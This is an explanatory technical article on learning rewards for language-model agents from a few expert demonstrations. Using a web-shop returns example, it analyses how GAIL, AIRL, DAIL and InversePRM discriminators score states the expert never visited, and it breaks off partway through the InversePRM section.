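# Rewards learned from a few agent demonstrations, and how they behave where no expert has been

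## What is a reward learned from expert demonstrations, and what is its coverage?

Learning a reward from demonstrations is a way to train an agent when nobody has written down how to score the task. Someone records a skilled person (or a stronger model) doing the task, and an algorithm fits a reward function to the recordings. This is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, because it works back from behaviour to a reward. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a higher score, then improves the agent against the fitted reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) lists predicting the behaviour of taxi drivers and planning the footsteps of four-legged robots among the early successes of inverse reinforcement learning. More recently, researchers have applied it to language model agents, which click through websites, edit code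 or call other software to finish a job for a user.

A fitted reward returns a number for every situation the agent can get into, including those that appear in none of the recordings. Whether that number means anything depends on how much of the agent's world the recordings cover, and a handful of recordings usually covers little of it.

### An agent's task as a series of decisions

An agent might be trained to handle requests on a shop's website, such as "return the kettle from my last order and refund my card". An employee who knows the site records herself handling three such requests. Each time, she signs in, opens the order list, picks the order, clicks "Return item", gives a reason, chooses a refund method and confirms. Each recording, called an expert trajectory or demonstration, is the sequence of pages she saw and actions she took. The agent in training is called the learner, and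 each of its attempts, from start to finish, is a rollout.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) models this kind of work as a turn-level Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of sequential choice. At each turn the agent is in a state, takes an action, and moves to a new state that depends on how the website responds. The state is the whole history of observations and actions, and the action is a block of text. In the shop, that block might contain some reasoning ("there are two kettles here, the later order is the right one") followed by a command (click the second "Return item" button). The agent's policy, written π(a|s), is the probability it gives to each action a in each state s. Ordinarily, a reward between 0 and 1 at the end records whether the task succeeded, but here that reward is missing.

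Because the state is the whole history, two rollouts that show the same order page are in different states if one went straight there and the other went through the help section first. The language model reads the whole history before it acts, so the detour can change which action it picks.

### Why not copy the actions, or check the result?

The simplest way to use three demonstrations is to train the model to predict the employee's next action from the history. This is behavioural cloning, and *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) points out that for language models it is the same as supervised fine-tuning. It takes little compute and needs no access to the website during training. However, the model is trained only on states the expert reached, and then has to act in the states its own actions lead to.

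Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the arithmetic in its plainest form. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε at each of H steps, and suppose it is completely lost after its first error. That error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and costs the remaining H−t+1 steps, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\lesssim\;\min\{H,\;\varepsilon H^2\}.$$

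With a 2% error rate, doubling a task from 20 to 40 steps more than triples the average loss, from about 3.7 steps' worth of reward to about 12.8. Both *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), on web agents, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) start from this quadratic worst case.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) also measured drift in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. They ran two coding models, both trained to clone Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten bug-fixing problems. They used an embedding model to turn the history at each turn into a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, then compared the clones' points with the expert's. The distance between the two sets dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. Random subsets of the expert's own rollouts stayed very close to one another throughout,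 so the gap isn't just noise between runs. It persisted even though the clones had trained on some 5,000 expert trajectories.

The quadratic law holds only under some assumptions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that with the usual logarithmic loss, a deterministic expert and one set of parameters for all time steps, the clone's shortfall is at most of order R·log|Π|/n. Here R is the largest total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies (which must include the expert's) and n is the number of trajectories. The length of the task does not appear in this bound. Rajaraman and colleagues instead treat the expert's choice in each state, at each step, as a separate fact to learn, and get a worst-case lower bound of order |S|H²/n for |S| states and H steps. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how far knowledge of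 one situation carries over to another. A language model shares its parameters across steps, so the first analysis probably fits it better. But with only three trajectories and an enormous policy class, even that bound guarantees very little.

One way to correct drift is to let the learner act and ask the expert what she would have done at each state it reaches. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, does this. It helps when mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues measure recoverability by the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the shop, opening the wrong tab takes a click to fix, but confirming the return of the wrong item may make the whole task fail. DAgger also needs an expert who is available to answer while the learner trains, and the employee isn't available after recording her three returns.

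A learned reward needs no further help from the expert and can, in principle, score the states the learner reaches. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish copying "how" an expert acts from inferring "why". The hope, as stated in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), is that a recovered reward lets an agent make goal-directed decisions "even in unseen states". This strong claim is the one that matters most when demonstrations are few, because a reward that is right only on the pages the expert visited can't guide a lost agent back to them.

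Much of this would be unnecessary if a program could check the result. For the kettle, a query to the shop's database might be enough, provided somebody with access writes it. For many tasks, such a check is hard to write. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a spreadsheet whose rows may come in several acceptable orders and a logo that meets the brief without matching any reference image. The paper instead tests language models as judges of whole trajectories. On the harder part of its benchmark, the best judge reached 80.9% balanced accuracy, where always giving the same verdict scores 50%.

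### The game between discriminator and learner

Most current methods fit the reward by means of a classifier. The discriminator D(s, a) takes a state and an action and outputs a probability that the step came from the expert. Training alternates. The learner makes a batch of rollouts; the discriminator trains on expert steps with the label 1 and learner steps with the label 0; then reinforcement learning adjusts the learner towards steps with a higher reward, where the reward is some increasing function of D. Then the cycle repeats. In symbols,

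$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

Each round of discriminator training raises the reward on the employee's steps and lowers it on the learner's. Early on, the differences are easy to find. For example, the learner clicks on adverts and the employee never does, so the reward for clicking on adverts falls. Once the learner stops doing that, the discriminator has to find subtler differences. The reward therefore keeps changing, and at any moment it reflects the contrast between the expert and the current learner, with no separate measure of whether the kettle was returned.

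This is the scheme of Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL (their formula swaps the two labels and adds a bonus for varied behaviour). Older methods often solved a full reinforcement-learning problem every time they adjusted the reward. Ho and Ermon proved that learning a reward and then optimising it amounts to finding a policy that visits states and actions about as often as the expert does, which let them replace the nested computation with small alternating steps. They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance. Cloning beat it on one task, a reaching arm. GAIL needed few demonstrations but a great deal of practice in the simulator, about as much as it had taken to train the experts from the true reward.

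GAIL produces a policy, and its discriminator is not much use afterwards. If the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe. Their method, AIRL, builds the learner's own action probability into the classifier:

$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

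The classifier can now output 0.5 while f still holds information, because the two terms balance only when f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. The function g is kept as the reward. The terms in h compare the next state s′, discounted by γ, with the current one, and absorb the part of the score that reflects only how promising a position is. Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one simulated environment and optimised it in another with different dynamics. A version of g that depended only on the state still produced good behaviour, while GAIL failed.

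AIRL was designed to address ambiguity in the reward, which is a different problem from having few demonstrations. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) calls inverse reinforcement learning "inherently ill-posed" because several distinct rewards can explain the same behaviour. This ambiguity would remain even with a million demonstrations.

For language models, there is also a practical reason to train the reward against the current policy. Classical maximum-entropy methods need a normalising constant computed over all possible states and actions. *rePIRL* (2026) describes this as intractable for a language model, so it uses samples from the current policy instead. Choudhury's InversePRM applies a related contrast between expert and learner steps to an agent that plays text games.

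### Occupancy, support and coverage

The quantity that GAIL matches has a name. The occupancy of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

The expert's support is the set of state-action pairs where her occupancy is above zero, which includes everything she might do, however rarely. (If the expert is a language model, nearly every string of text has some tiny probability, so in practice "above zero" has to mean "above negligible".) Coverage is the narrower set of pairs that the available demonstrations contain or closely resemble, so it also depends on which of the expert's behavior was recorded.

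Ho and Ermon noted that in a large environment, a finite sample gives most state-action pairs a measured expert occupancy of exactly zero. A learner that matched the sample exactly could never visit those pairs, "simply due to lack of data". They relied on a neural network to smooth over these gaps.

Expert demonstrations cover almost none of the states a text agent can reach. The state is the full history, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of every token the agent wrote and every response the site gave. Suppose the expert is a language model that writes 100 tokens per turn and gives each one a fairly high probability, 80%. The chance that it writes the same turn again is about two in ten billion, and the chance that it repeats eight such turns is below 10⁻⁷⁷. A human recording may contain no written reasoning, but order numbers, dates and customer names still differ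 from one return to the next. With either kind of expert, a history essentially never repeats exactly past the first page or two.

Counting only exact matches would therefore put coverage at zero for any demonstration set of practical size. Coverage depends instead on which histories the discriminator treats as alike. In PARED, the method introduced in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the practitioner controls this by picking a fixed feature map. The discriminator receives only the features of each response, so two responses with the same features get the same reward. When a discriminator reads raw text, training determines which histories it treats as alike, and this can't be inspected in advance. Three demonstrations of kettle returns might cover returns of every toaster and lamp in the shop if the network ignores the product, but only those three returns if it relies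 on the order numbers. Lauffer and colleagues' drift curves also depend on how similarity is defined, since a different embedding model would measure distance differently.

### How many demonstrations people have

Public datasets contain many more than three human demonstrations, but these are spread thinly across many tasks. *CUA-Suite* (2026) contains over 10,000 task demonstrations on 87 desktop applications, in about 55 hours of video. That is roughly 115 demonstrations per application and an average of 20 seconds per demonstration, so most of these tasks must be short. The recordings behind AgentHorizon, a benchmark Lù and colleagues made to test judges, are closer to real office work. The 850 recordings total 166 hours, or about 12 minutes each on average, and the median benchmark item has 121 steps. Reviewers spent 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes per recording, confirming that the recordings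 did not satisfy a closely related instruction.

*AgentSynth* (2025) assumes a labour rate of 2 to 25 dollars an hour when it prices human datasets. Its own machine-generated trajectories cost 60 cents each, which it describes as much cheaper than human annotation for complex tasks with long trajectories. It quotes 27 to 55 cents per trajectory for three other synthetic datasets. These prices help explain why coding agents learn mostly from other models. The training sets that Lauffer and colleagues compare are all model-generated and range from 491 to 8,943 trajectories.

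Cheap synthetic data doesn't remove the problem of few demonstrations. Generating it requires a model that can already do the task, and often a way to tell which of its attempts succeeded. A shop with its own returns procedure may have neither. Paying people to grade the learner's steps is expensive. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), annotators spent 5 to 20 hours per task labelling the steps of agents' trajectories. A process reward, which scores each step, would be far cheaper if it could be learned from a few recordings.

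### Where the recordings stop

A state can be missing from the demonstrations because the recordings happened to miss it, even though the expert sometimes visits it. More recordings fix this. In a small world with |S| states and a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues bound a clone's error rate on the expert's own states by something on the order of |S|/N, where N is the number of recordings. With three recordings and more than three states, the bound exceeds one and is therefore uninformative, but it shrinks as N grows. A state can also be missing because the expert would never go there, in which case no number of recordings of that expert will include it.

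Recording rules can change which states the demonstrations cover. According to *OpenCUA* (2025), earlier projects asked annotators for "gold" trajectories in which every step is correct, and this limits a model's ability to detect and recover from errors. If experts must re-record until a run is flawless, the data leaves out the misclicks they would normally make and correct.

The learner now uses the shop's site, with the three returns as its only demonstrations. It reaches three situations that none of them include.

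- (a) The site signs it out while it is still composing its reasoning, and it lands on an expired-session page. The employee meets this page now and then, just not in three brisk recordings. The right response is to sign in again and carry on.
- (b) It finds a "Return an item" link on the account page that leads straight to the return form and skips the order list. This shorter route is perfectly valid. The employee has never noticed the link, so it lies outside her support, though a colleague down the hall may use it every day.
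- (c) It opens a "Compare refund options" page whose buttons lead to a details page and back again. It can go round for as long as its step limit allows without ever submitting the return. No competent person would do this, so no recording of competent work will show it.

Such loops occur in practice. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failures of their 32-billion-parameter coding model before they trained it on expert corrections. Of the failed runs in which the model never submitted a fix, 58% were stuck in a loop.

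A sensible reward would give signing in again a value of zero or slightly above, score the shorter route at least as high as the employee's own, and give the circling a total of zero, however many turns it lasts. The three recordings are equally consistent with a reward that gives all of these behaviors positive values and one that gives them all negative values.

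## What score does a discriminator give where no expert has been?

A discriminator compares how often the expert and the learner take a given step. For an ideal discriminator, an exact formula describes this comparison and shows which scores are based on data.

### The best possible discriminator

Take one state-action pair, such as choosing "Refund to card" on the return form. Let ρ_E be its occupancy under the expert and ρ_π its occupancy under the current learner. The pair contributes ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1−D) to the discriminator's objective. If D can take any value at this pair without affecting its values elsewhere, the best value is the one where the derivative is zero:

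$$\frac{\rho_E}{D}-\frac{\rho_\pi}{1-D}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D^*=\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E+\rho_\pi}.$$

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) proves this result and restates it in terms of the logit, the network's output before a sigmoid converts it to a probability. The ideal logit is log(ρ_E/ρ_π). If the expert takes the step 8 times for every 2 times the learner does, D is 0.8. This value means that the expert takes the step four times as often as the learner, and it does not measure the chance that the step is right.

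Three ways of turning D into a reward are common. Ho and Ermon use −log(1−D), which is never negative. Others use log D, which is never positive. AIRL uses the sum of these two, log D − log(1−D), which equals the logit. With natural logarithms, the 8-to-2 pair gets rewards of about 1.61, −0.22 and 1.39.

| How often each takes the step | D* | −log(1−D) | log D | log D − log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
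| Expert 8, learner 2 | 0.8 | 1.61 | −0.22 | 1.39 |
| Expert 5, learner 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Expert 8, learner 0 | 1 | +∞ | 0 | +∞ |
| Expert 0, learner 2 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Expert 0, learner 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

All of this assumes equal numbers of expert and learner steps in each training batch. If learner steps outnumber expert steps ten to one, the 8-to-2 pair gets D = 8/28, or about 0.29, and its AIRL reward becomes negative. It is easy to unbalance the batches by mistake when there are three short recordings and thousands of learner steps.

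### Four regions

The score works as intended where both the expert and the learner go, rising on steps the learner takes less often than the expert and falling on steps it takes more often.

The discriminator's score approaches 1 on pages that only the expert visits. The learner is rewarded only for steps it takes, so a high score on the refund form, for example, has no effect until a rollout reaches that form.

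Where only the learner goes, the ideal score is 0 everywhere. If the learner wanders into the shop's help section, the first help page and the tenth both score 0, even though the first is one click from the way out and the tenth is ten. Because the reward is equally low on every help page, the learner can't tell from it which click leads back. Reinforcement learning can partly make up for this, because it credits an action with the rewards that follow it. The learner can pick up the click back to the order list, but only after some rollout has made that click by chance and then scored well.

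If neither the expert nor the policy visits a state-action pair, ρ_E and ρ_π are both zero there, so the pair contributes nothing to the classification loss, whether D is 0.01, 0.99 or any other value. The network's output for that pair depends on how it generalises from the steps it trained on.

### In what sense the score is arbitrary

The scores in that last region are arbitrary in one respect. Two networks can fit the same training steps equally well, yet one may score a new page 0.05 and the other 0.95, and the demonstrations give no basis for choosing between them.

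After training, the score is a fixed function of the page rather than a random number. It depends on the network's architecture, starting weights, pretraining and regularisation (any term that discourages extreme fits). Pages that the network treats as alike get similar scores. If the logit can change by at most L per unit of distance, nearby pages are guaranteed to have similar scores. At distance d from an expert step with a logit of 3, the logit lies between 3 − Ld and 3 + Ld. With L = 1 and d = 0.5, D is at least 0.92. With d = 5, the logit can be anything from −2 to 8, so D can be anything from about 0.12 to nearly 1. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) penalises the discriminator's gradient, which encourages such a limit without guaranteeing it.

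So the score is informative near the data and becomes less informative with distance, measured in the features the network uses. Nobody can tell from the score alone how far a page is from the data, because an unfamiliar page can get 0.95 just as a familiar one can.

In *CLARE*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) call the resulting mistakes reward extrapolation error. They attribute the error to partial coverage combined with a very flexible reward network, and say the ambiguity of rewards makes it worse. They study the offline setting, where the algorithm can't try anything in the real environment, so nothing corrects a bad extrapolation.

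Changing the discriminator's architecture changes how it extrapolates but doesn't supply the missing data. In *FM-IRL*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) fit a generative model to both expert and learner steps and use its error as a distance to each group. Their discriminator's logit is the distance to the learner's data minus the distance to the expert's. On a page far from both, both distances are large, and the sign of the score depends on which happens to be slightly larger. Wan and colleagues warn that such an expressive discriminator can easily overfit the expert data and give misleading rewards on unseen states. Partly for this reason, they add a second term that pulls the learner's actions towards the expert's.

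### What retraining corrects

GAIL and AIRL retrain the discriminator throughout, which protects against some of these errors. Suppose the network happens to give the "Compare refund options" page a score of 0.9. The correction takes several steps:

1. Some rollout reaches the page and collects a high reward.
2. Reinforcement learning makes the learner go there more often.
3. The next batch contains many of these visits, all with the label 0, and no expert visits.
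4. The discriminator trains on them, and the page's score falls towards 0.

An error in the discriminator's scores can be corrected only after the learner has found and exploited it. A large website may have thousands of pages with unjustified high scores, and how many of them one correction fixes depends on how the network generalises.

A correction may not last. When the learner stops visiting the page, the page drops out of new batches, and later updates to the network can raise its score again. Kostrikov and colleagues sample the discriminator's learner steps from all earlier rounds, which keeps old mistakes in the training data. They did this to reduce the practice needed in the environment. They report that GAIL can learn most of the standard simulated robot tasks from about 200 expert steps but may need up to 25 million learner steps, which would take 289 days at one step per second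 in a single browser. Their method cut practice by a factor of 10 on average.

If someone freezes the discriminator and uses it to train a new agent, step 3 never happens, so the new agent can exploit a high score for as long as training lasts.

Retraining also can't repair a score that is too low. The learner avoids pages with low scores, so it produces little new data about them, and any data it does produce is labelled 0. The expired-session page from situation (a) never appears in the three recordings, so its expert occupancy is zero. If the learner signs in again and carries on, the ideal discriminator for this sample lowers the score of those steps to 0. It does the same for the shorter route in (b) and the endless circling in (c). Continued training therefore pushes a sensible recovery, a better route and a useless loop towards the same score, unless the network relates some of them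 to steps in the recordings.

### Three demonstrations are easy to memorise

The four regions describe true occupancies, but the discriminator trains on a sample. Three returns of seven steps each give it 21 expert examples. Histories almost never repeat exactly, so the region that both the employee and the learner visit is practically empty in this sample, even if the learner handles returns just as the employee does.

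A sufficiently flexible network can separate such data perfectly. It learns to output D near 1 for the 21 recorded steps and near 0 for everything from the learner, perhaps by using the order numbers or phrasing that reveals who wrote the step. The training loss keeps falling as the logits grow. If the learner matched the expert, the right score would be 0.5 on every step, but the fitted discriminator would still give the learner's steps about 0.

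Suppose the discriminator D gives 0.001 to a good step and 0.0001 to a bad one. Under −log(1−D), the rewards are about 0.001 and 0.0001, which are hard to tell apart amid training noise. Under log D, they are about −6.9 and −9.2, a clear difference. However, this difference reflects how far the network's logits happened to spread, and no comparison of visit rates supports it.

Fu and colleagues ran into this problem with 50 demonstrations. They compared AIRL and GAIL with a method whose discriminator scores whole trajectories, so it had only 50 expert examples and would have only three if given three demonstrations. On a simulated four-legged "ant", the trajectory method scored 461, against 1,239 for AIRL and 1,359 for GAIL. They concluded that a discriminator trained on whole trajectories easily overfits and gives a poor learning signal.

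One remedy is to update the learner several times for each update of the discriminator, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) do in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Another is regularisation, but it does not always help. Chirra and colleagues tested GAIL on three small arcade games, with 10 demonstrations per game, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert. GAIL averaged 0.85 with no regularisation, 0.73 with a gradient penalty and 0.32 with spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input. Making a discriminator too smooth to memorise the demonstrations may also stop it from distinguishing real mistakes from expert play.

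### Rewards that favour long or short attempts

The sign of the reward also matters, because attempts differ in length. When an attempt ends, the rewards stop, which is equivalent to a reward of zero from then on. The learner therefore does better by continuing if the reward at every step is positive, and by stopping if it is negative.

Here is what three behaviours in the shop would earn at one moment in training, with made-up but plausible scores and no discounting. The learner can take at most 40 steps.

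| Behaviour | Steps | D at each step | −log(1−D) | log D | log D − log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the return | 7 | 0.5 | 4.9 | −4.9 | 0 |
| Circles the refund pages | 40 | 0.3 | 14.3 | −48.2 | −33.9 |
| Gives up at once | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

The discriminator ranks the steps sensibly in every row, but circling gets the highest total reward under the first form and giving up gets the highest under the second. Completing the return gets the highest only under the AIRL form, and early in training it may not. If the learner's attempts at a return score 0.4 per step, completing one gets a total reward of −2.8, which is worse than giving up. Kostrikov and colleagues describe this early negative bias in AIRL. It arises because the discriminator can easily recognise an untrained learner, so nearly every step has a negative reward and the learner does better by ending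 the episode quickly.

They also show that retraining needn't stop a loop. Their example has three abstract states, but it fits the shop. The employee opens the return form and submits it. The learner opens the form, clicks back, opens it again and then submits it. Opening the form makes up half of the steps in both cases, so D is 0.5 and the reward −log(1−D) is 0.69. Submitting makes up half of her steps and a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. Clicking back scores 0. With a discount of 0.99, her route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44. However many laps the learner adds, opening the form is still half of its steps, so the reward for opening it stays at 0.69. (A discriminator that reads the whole history could tell the second opening from the first. The example applies to the extent that it judges the current page and ignores the repetition.)

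More demonstrations don't remove this bias. Kostrikov and colleagues gave the −log(1−D) method 600 human demonstrations of a robot arm task in which speed mattered, and it failed completely. The bias can also make a reward look better than it is. On a task where a one-legged hopping robot scores by staying upright, they replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that returned 0.5 for everything. Without any expert data, the learner still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. Good performance on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator learned anything.

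Their fix is to learn a reward for having finished. After an attempt ends, the agent moves to an artificial "absorbing" state and stays there, and the discriminator scores that state like any other. With this change, their method quickly learned the robot arm task. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the fix turns a task of limited length into an endless one and needs extra code around the environment. For agents like the one in the shop, a submitted return and an abandoned one also lead to the same later rewards, because the artificial state contains only a flag that the attempt is over, so the discriminator can distinguish them only by the earlier steps.

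### Searching for a better mapping

Chirra and colleagues asked whether some other function of the logit would work better than the usual ones. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write candidate functions by combining pairs of earlier ones. They trained a learner with each candidate on a simplified version of the game *Space Invaders*, and kept the candidates whose learners behaved most like the expert. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best function of the logit x was

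$$r(x)=0.5\cdot\text{sigmoid}(x)\cdot[\tanh(x)+1]=\frac{D^3}{D^2+(1-D)^2}.$$

The resulting method, DAIL, uses a reward that always lies between 0 and 1 and drops quickly once the learner takes a step much more often than the expert does. On the game used for the search, DAIL's final score was 12.5% higher than that of GAIL, the best existing method. On two other small arcade games, DAIL beat all four existing mappings. On a set of simulated robot tasks, it had the best mean, though AIRL had a slightly better median. It also beat GAIL under three of the five regularisation settings tested.

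Their explanation is based on the rewards for steps that look nothing like the expert's. During training, most logits were between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2, which they associate with nearly random play. As the logit drops from −0.5 to −2, GAIL's reward falls to 0.13, about a quarter of its starting value. DAIL's falls to 0.002, about a fiftieth of its starting value, so DAIL gives bad steps almost no reward. They also suspect that negative rewards encouraged AIRL and the log D method to end games early, since both did poorly on the arcade games.

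Another method, FAIRL, uses a very different mapping, −x·eˣ. It gives the 8-to-2 pair a reward of about −5.5, whereas the three usual rewards all score that pair as one of the better steps. FAIRL performed poorly on both sets of tasks.

DAIL weakens the incentive to loop but doesn't remove it, because its reward is still always positive. With the scores in the table above, completing the return earns 1.75 and circling earns 1.86, whereas under GAIL's reward circling earned almost three times as much as completing the return. Chirra and colleagues also note that DAIL has no theoretical guarantee, and they tested it only on games and simulated robots. More importantly for a learner with few demonstrations, a mapping can only transform the score it receives. If the discriminator gives an unfamiliar refund page a logit of 3 for no good reason, DAIL turns that into a reward of 0.95.

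### Many rewards, one behaviour

The ambiguity that would survive a million demonstrations has a simple extreme case: a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the employee's. Fu and colleagues describe a more useful family of examples, called shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

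The best behaviour stays the same for every choice of Φ. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except at the two ends, so they can't make one route from the same start better than another (provided Φ is zero once the task is over). For example, if Φ counts how much of the return is done, the learner gains a little at each page forward and loses it again when it goes back. Apart from a small effect of discounting, a full lap of the refund pages adds up to zero, as a sensible reward should in situation (c). GAIL's reward doesn't have this cancelling form.

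Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out a standard model that shows where the ambiguity comes from. The expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q is the total reward she can expect after that action (with a bonus for varied behaviour). Adding the same number to Q for every action in a state does not change her choices, so they show only how the actions within a state compare with each other. Economists use the same model and resolve the ambiguity by assuming they already know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In the shop, this might mean knowing the reward for closing the browser on every page.

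The demonstrations are also ambiguous about pages the employee never opens, because she makes no choices there to compare. At most, her not opening a page suggests that going there is no better than what she did, which puts an upper limit on the page's value but no lower limit. Even the upper limit holds only if she knew about the page. In situation (b), she never noticed the "Return an item" link, so treating her behaviour as a considered choice would wrongly mark the link as a bad option.

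### When AIRL can separate the reward from shaping

In AIRL, the h terms are meant to absorb shaping so that g holds only the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that when the true reward depends only on the state and actions have predictable results, the ideal g equals the true reward plus a constant, and the ideal h equals the value of each state plus a constant. If g can also depend on the action, it may learn which actions the expert preferred on the original site. It would then still reward clicking the "Return item" button after a redesign that sends the button to a help page.

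The experiments support this distinction. In a small artificial world with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward. After the world's rules changed, an agent trained with the version that also used actions did only slightly better than random behaviour. With two of the ant's legs disabled, a policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the original GAIL policy.

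The proof also requires every state in the environment to be linked to every other, a condition Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. *f-IRL* (2020) calls this condition mild and says that all of its test environments can meet it.

Zhang and colleagues show that this condition isn't always enough. In their counterexample, states 1 and 3 lead only to themselves, and state 2 leads to each of the three with probability 1/3. State 2 links all of them, so the condition holds. But as the discount approaches 1, shaping values of 0, ½ and 1 satisfy the equations, as do three equal values. Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter condition, that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the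 number of states. They concede that nobody can test this when the dynamics are unknown, but expect messy real-world data to satisfy it.

That expectation seems too optimistic for agent tasks. If an attempt can end in two separate final states, such as "return submitted" and "return abandoned", each leads only to itself. The rank is then at most |S| − 2, however noisy the rest of the site is, so the stricter guarantee doesn't apply.

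The original condition also fails if the state is the whole history. Every history has exactly one predecessor, the same history without its last step, so two histories are linked only if they differ only in their last step. Most pairs differ in more. As a result, reward can move between a page and the pages after it. For example, adding 5 to the reward of one history and subtracting 5/γ from every history that can follow it leaves all choices unchanged. To prevent this, different histories must count as the same state in the reward, for example by making it depend only on the current page.

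A lack of data makes the separation even harder. The proofs assume an ideal discriminator and full knowledge of the expert's behaviour. Three recordings of seven steps give 21 equations, one for each step. If no histories repeat, they contain 21 unknown values of g and 24 of h. Sharing parameters across states reduces this freedom, but the solution that training finds then depends on the network's design. The recordings also show only one of the pages that could follow each history. If g has an extra 5 on the order list, training can offset it with a subtraction on the page the employee opened next. Whether the other pages the learner could open from there also get a subtraction depends on how the network generalises. If they don't, the learner keeps the 5 when it opens them.

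## What happens when a language-model agent is trained on such a reward?

Choudhury trained a language-model agent on a reward learned from demonstrations and measured how often it then finished its tasks. The method, InversePRM, differs from GAIL and AIRL in what the classifier learns. Instead of a reward for one action, it learns a Q-value, the total reward the agent can expect from that action onwards. ("PRM" stands for process reward model.)

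The two quantities are linked, because the reward for a step is the drop in Q from that step to the next:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a').$$

If the agent can expect 5 units of reward from the order list onwards and 4 from the next page onwards, the click between them earned 1 (ignoring discounting). Training the agent requires Q, so learning Q directly avoids a separate calculation.

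### How InversePRM works

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current agent attempts the tasks. Its transitions (a state, an action and the state that followed) join a pool that also holds those of all earlier rounds. The expert's transitions form a separate set.
2. For every transition in both sets, the current agent picks a fresh next action a′ in the state s′ that followed. This replaces whatever the expert or the earlier agent did there.
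3. A classifier trains to output 1 for expert transitions and 0 for the agent's. Its output is the sigmoid σ of the difference z = Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′).
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent towards actions with a higher Q, with a penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy.

The loss in step 3 is standard binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log\sigma(z)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\big[\log(1-\sigma(z))\big].$$

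(The paper prints the second term with a plus sign. Minimising that version would push the agent's own transitions towards the label 1, so the sign must be a misprint.)

In step 4, the agent writes alternative actions for the same state, Q ranks them, and training makes the higher-ranked one more likely. The penalty is there because Q was fitted to the previous agent's rollouts and becomes less reliable as the new agent moves away from them.

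The pool in step 1 keeps old mistakes in the training data, as Kostrikov and colleagues' method does. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues tested a similar idea on chat answers in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Half of each discriminator batch came from a store of 4,096 earlier comparisons between the teacher's answers and the student's. Average scores were 1 to 2 percentage points higher than with a discriminator trained only on the latest answers.

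### Which values the loss raises and lowers

The derivative of the loss with respect to z is −(1−σ(z)) for an expert transition and σ(z) for an agent transition. Each transition therefore moves two Q-values in opposite directions.

| Action | Effect on its Q-value |
|---|---|
| The expert's recorded action | Raises it |
| The agent's fresh choice on the page the expert reached next | Lowers it |
| The agent's action in a past rollout | Lowers it |
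| The agent's fresh choice on the page that followed its own action | Raises it |
| An action that nobody recorded or sampled | No direct effect |

The second row gives the classifier negative examples on the expert's own pages. Suppose the employee picks the right order, and on the next page the current agent would click "Contact seller". The loss lowers the value of that click, while the employee's next recorded transition raises the value of "Return item". If the agent would also click "Return item", the two effects roughly cancel.

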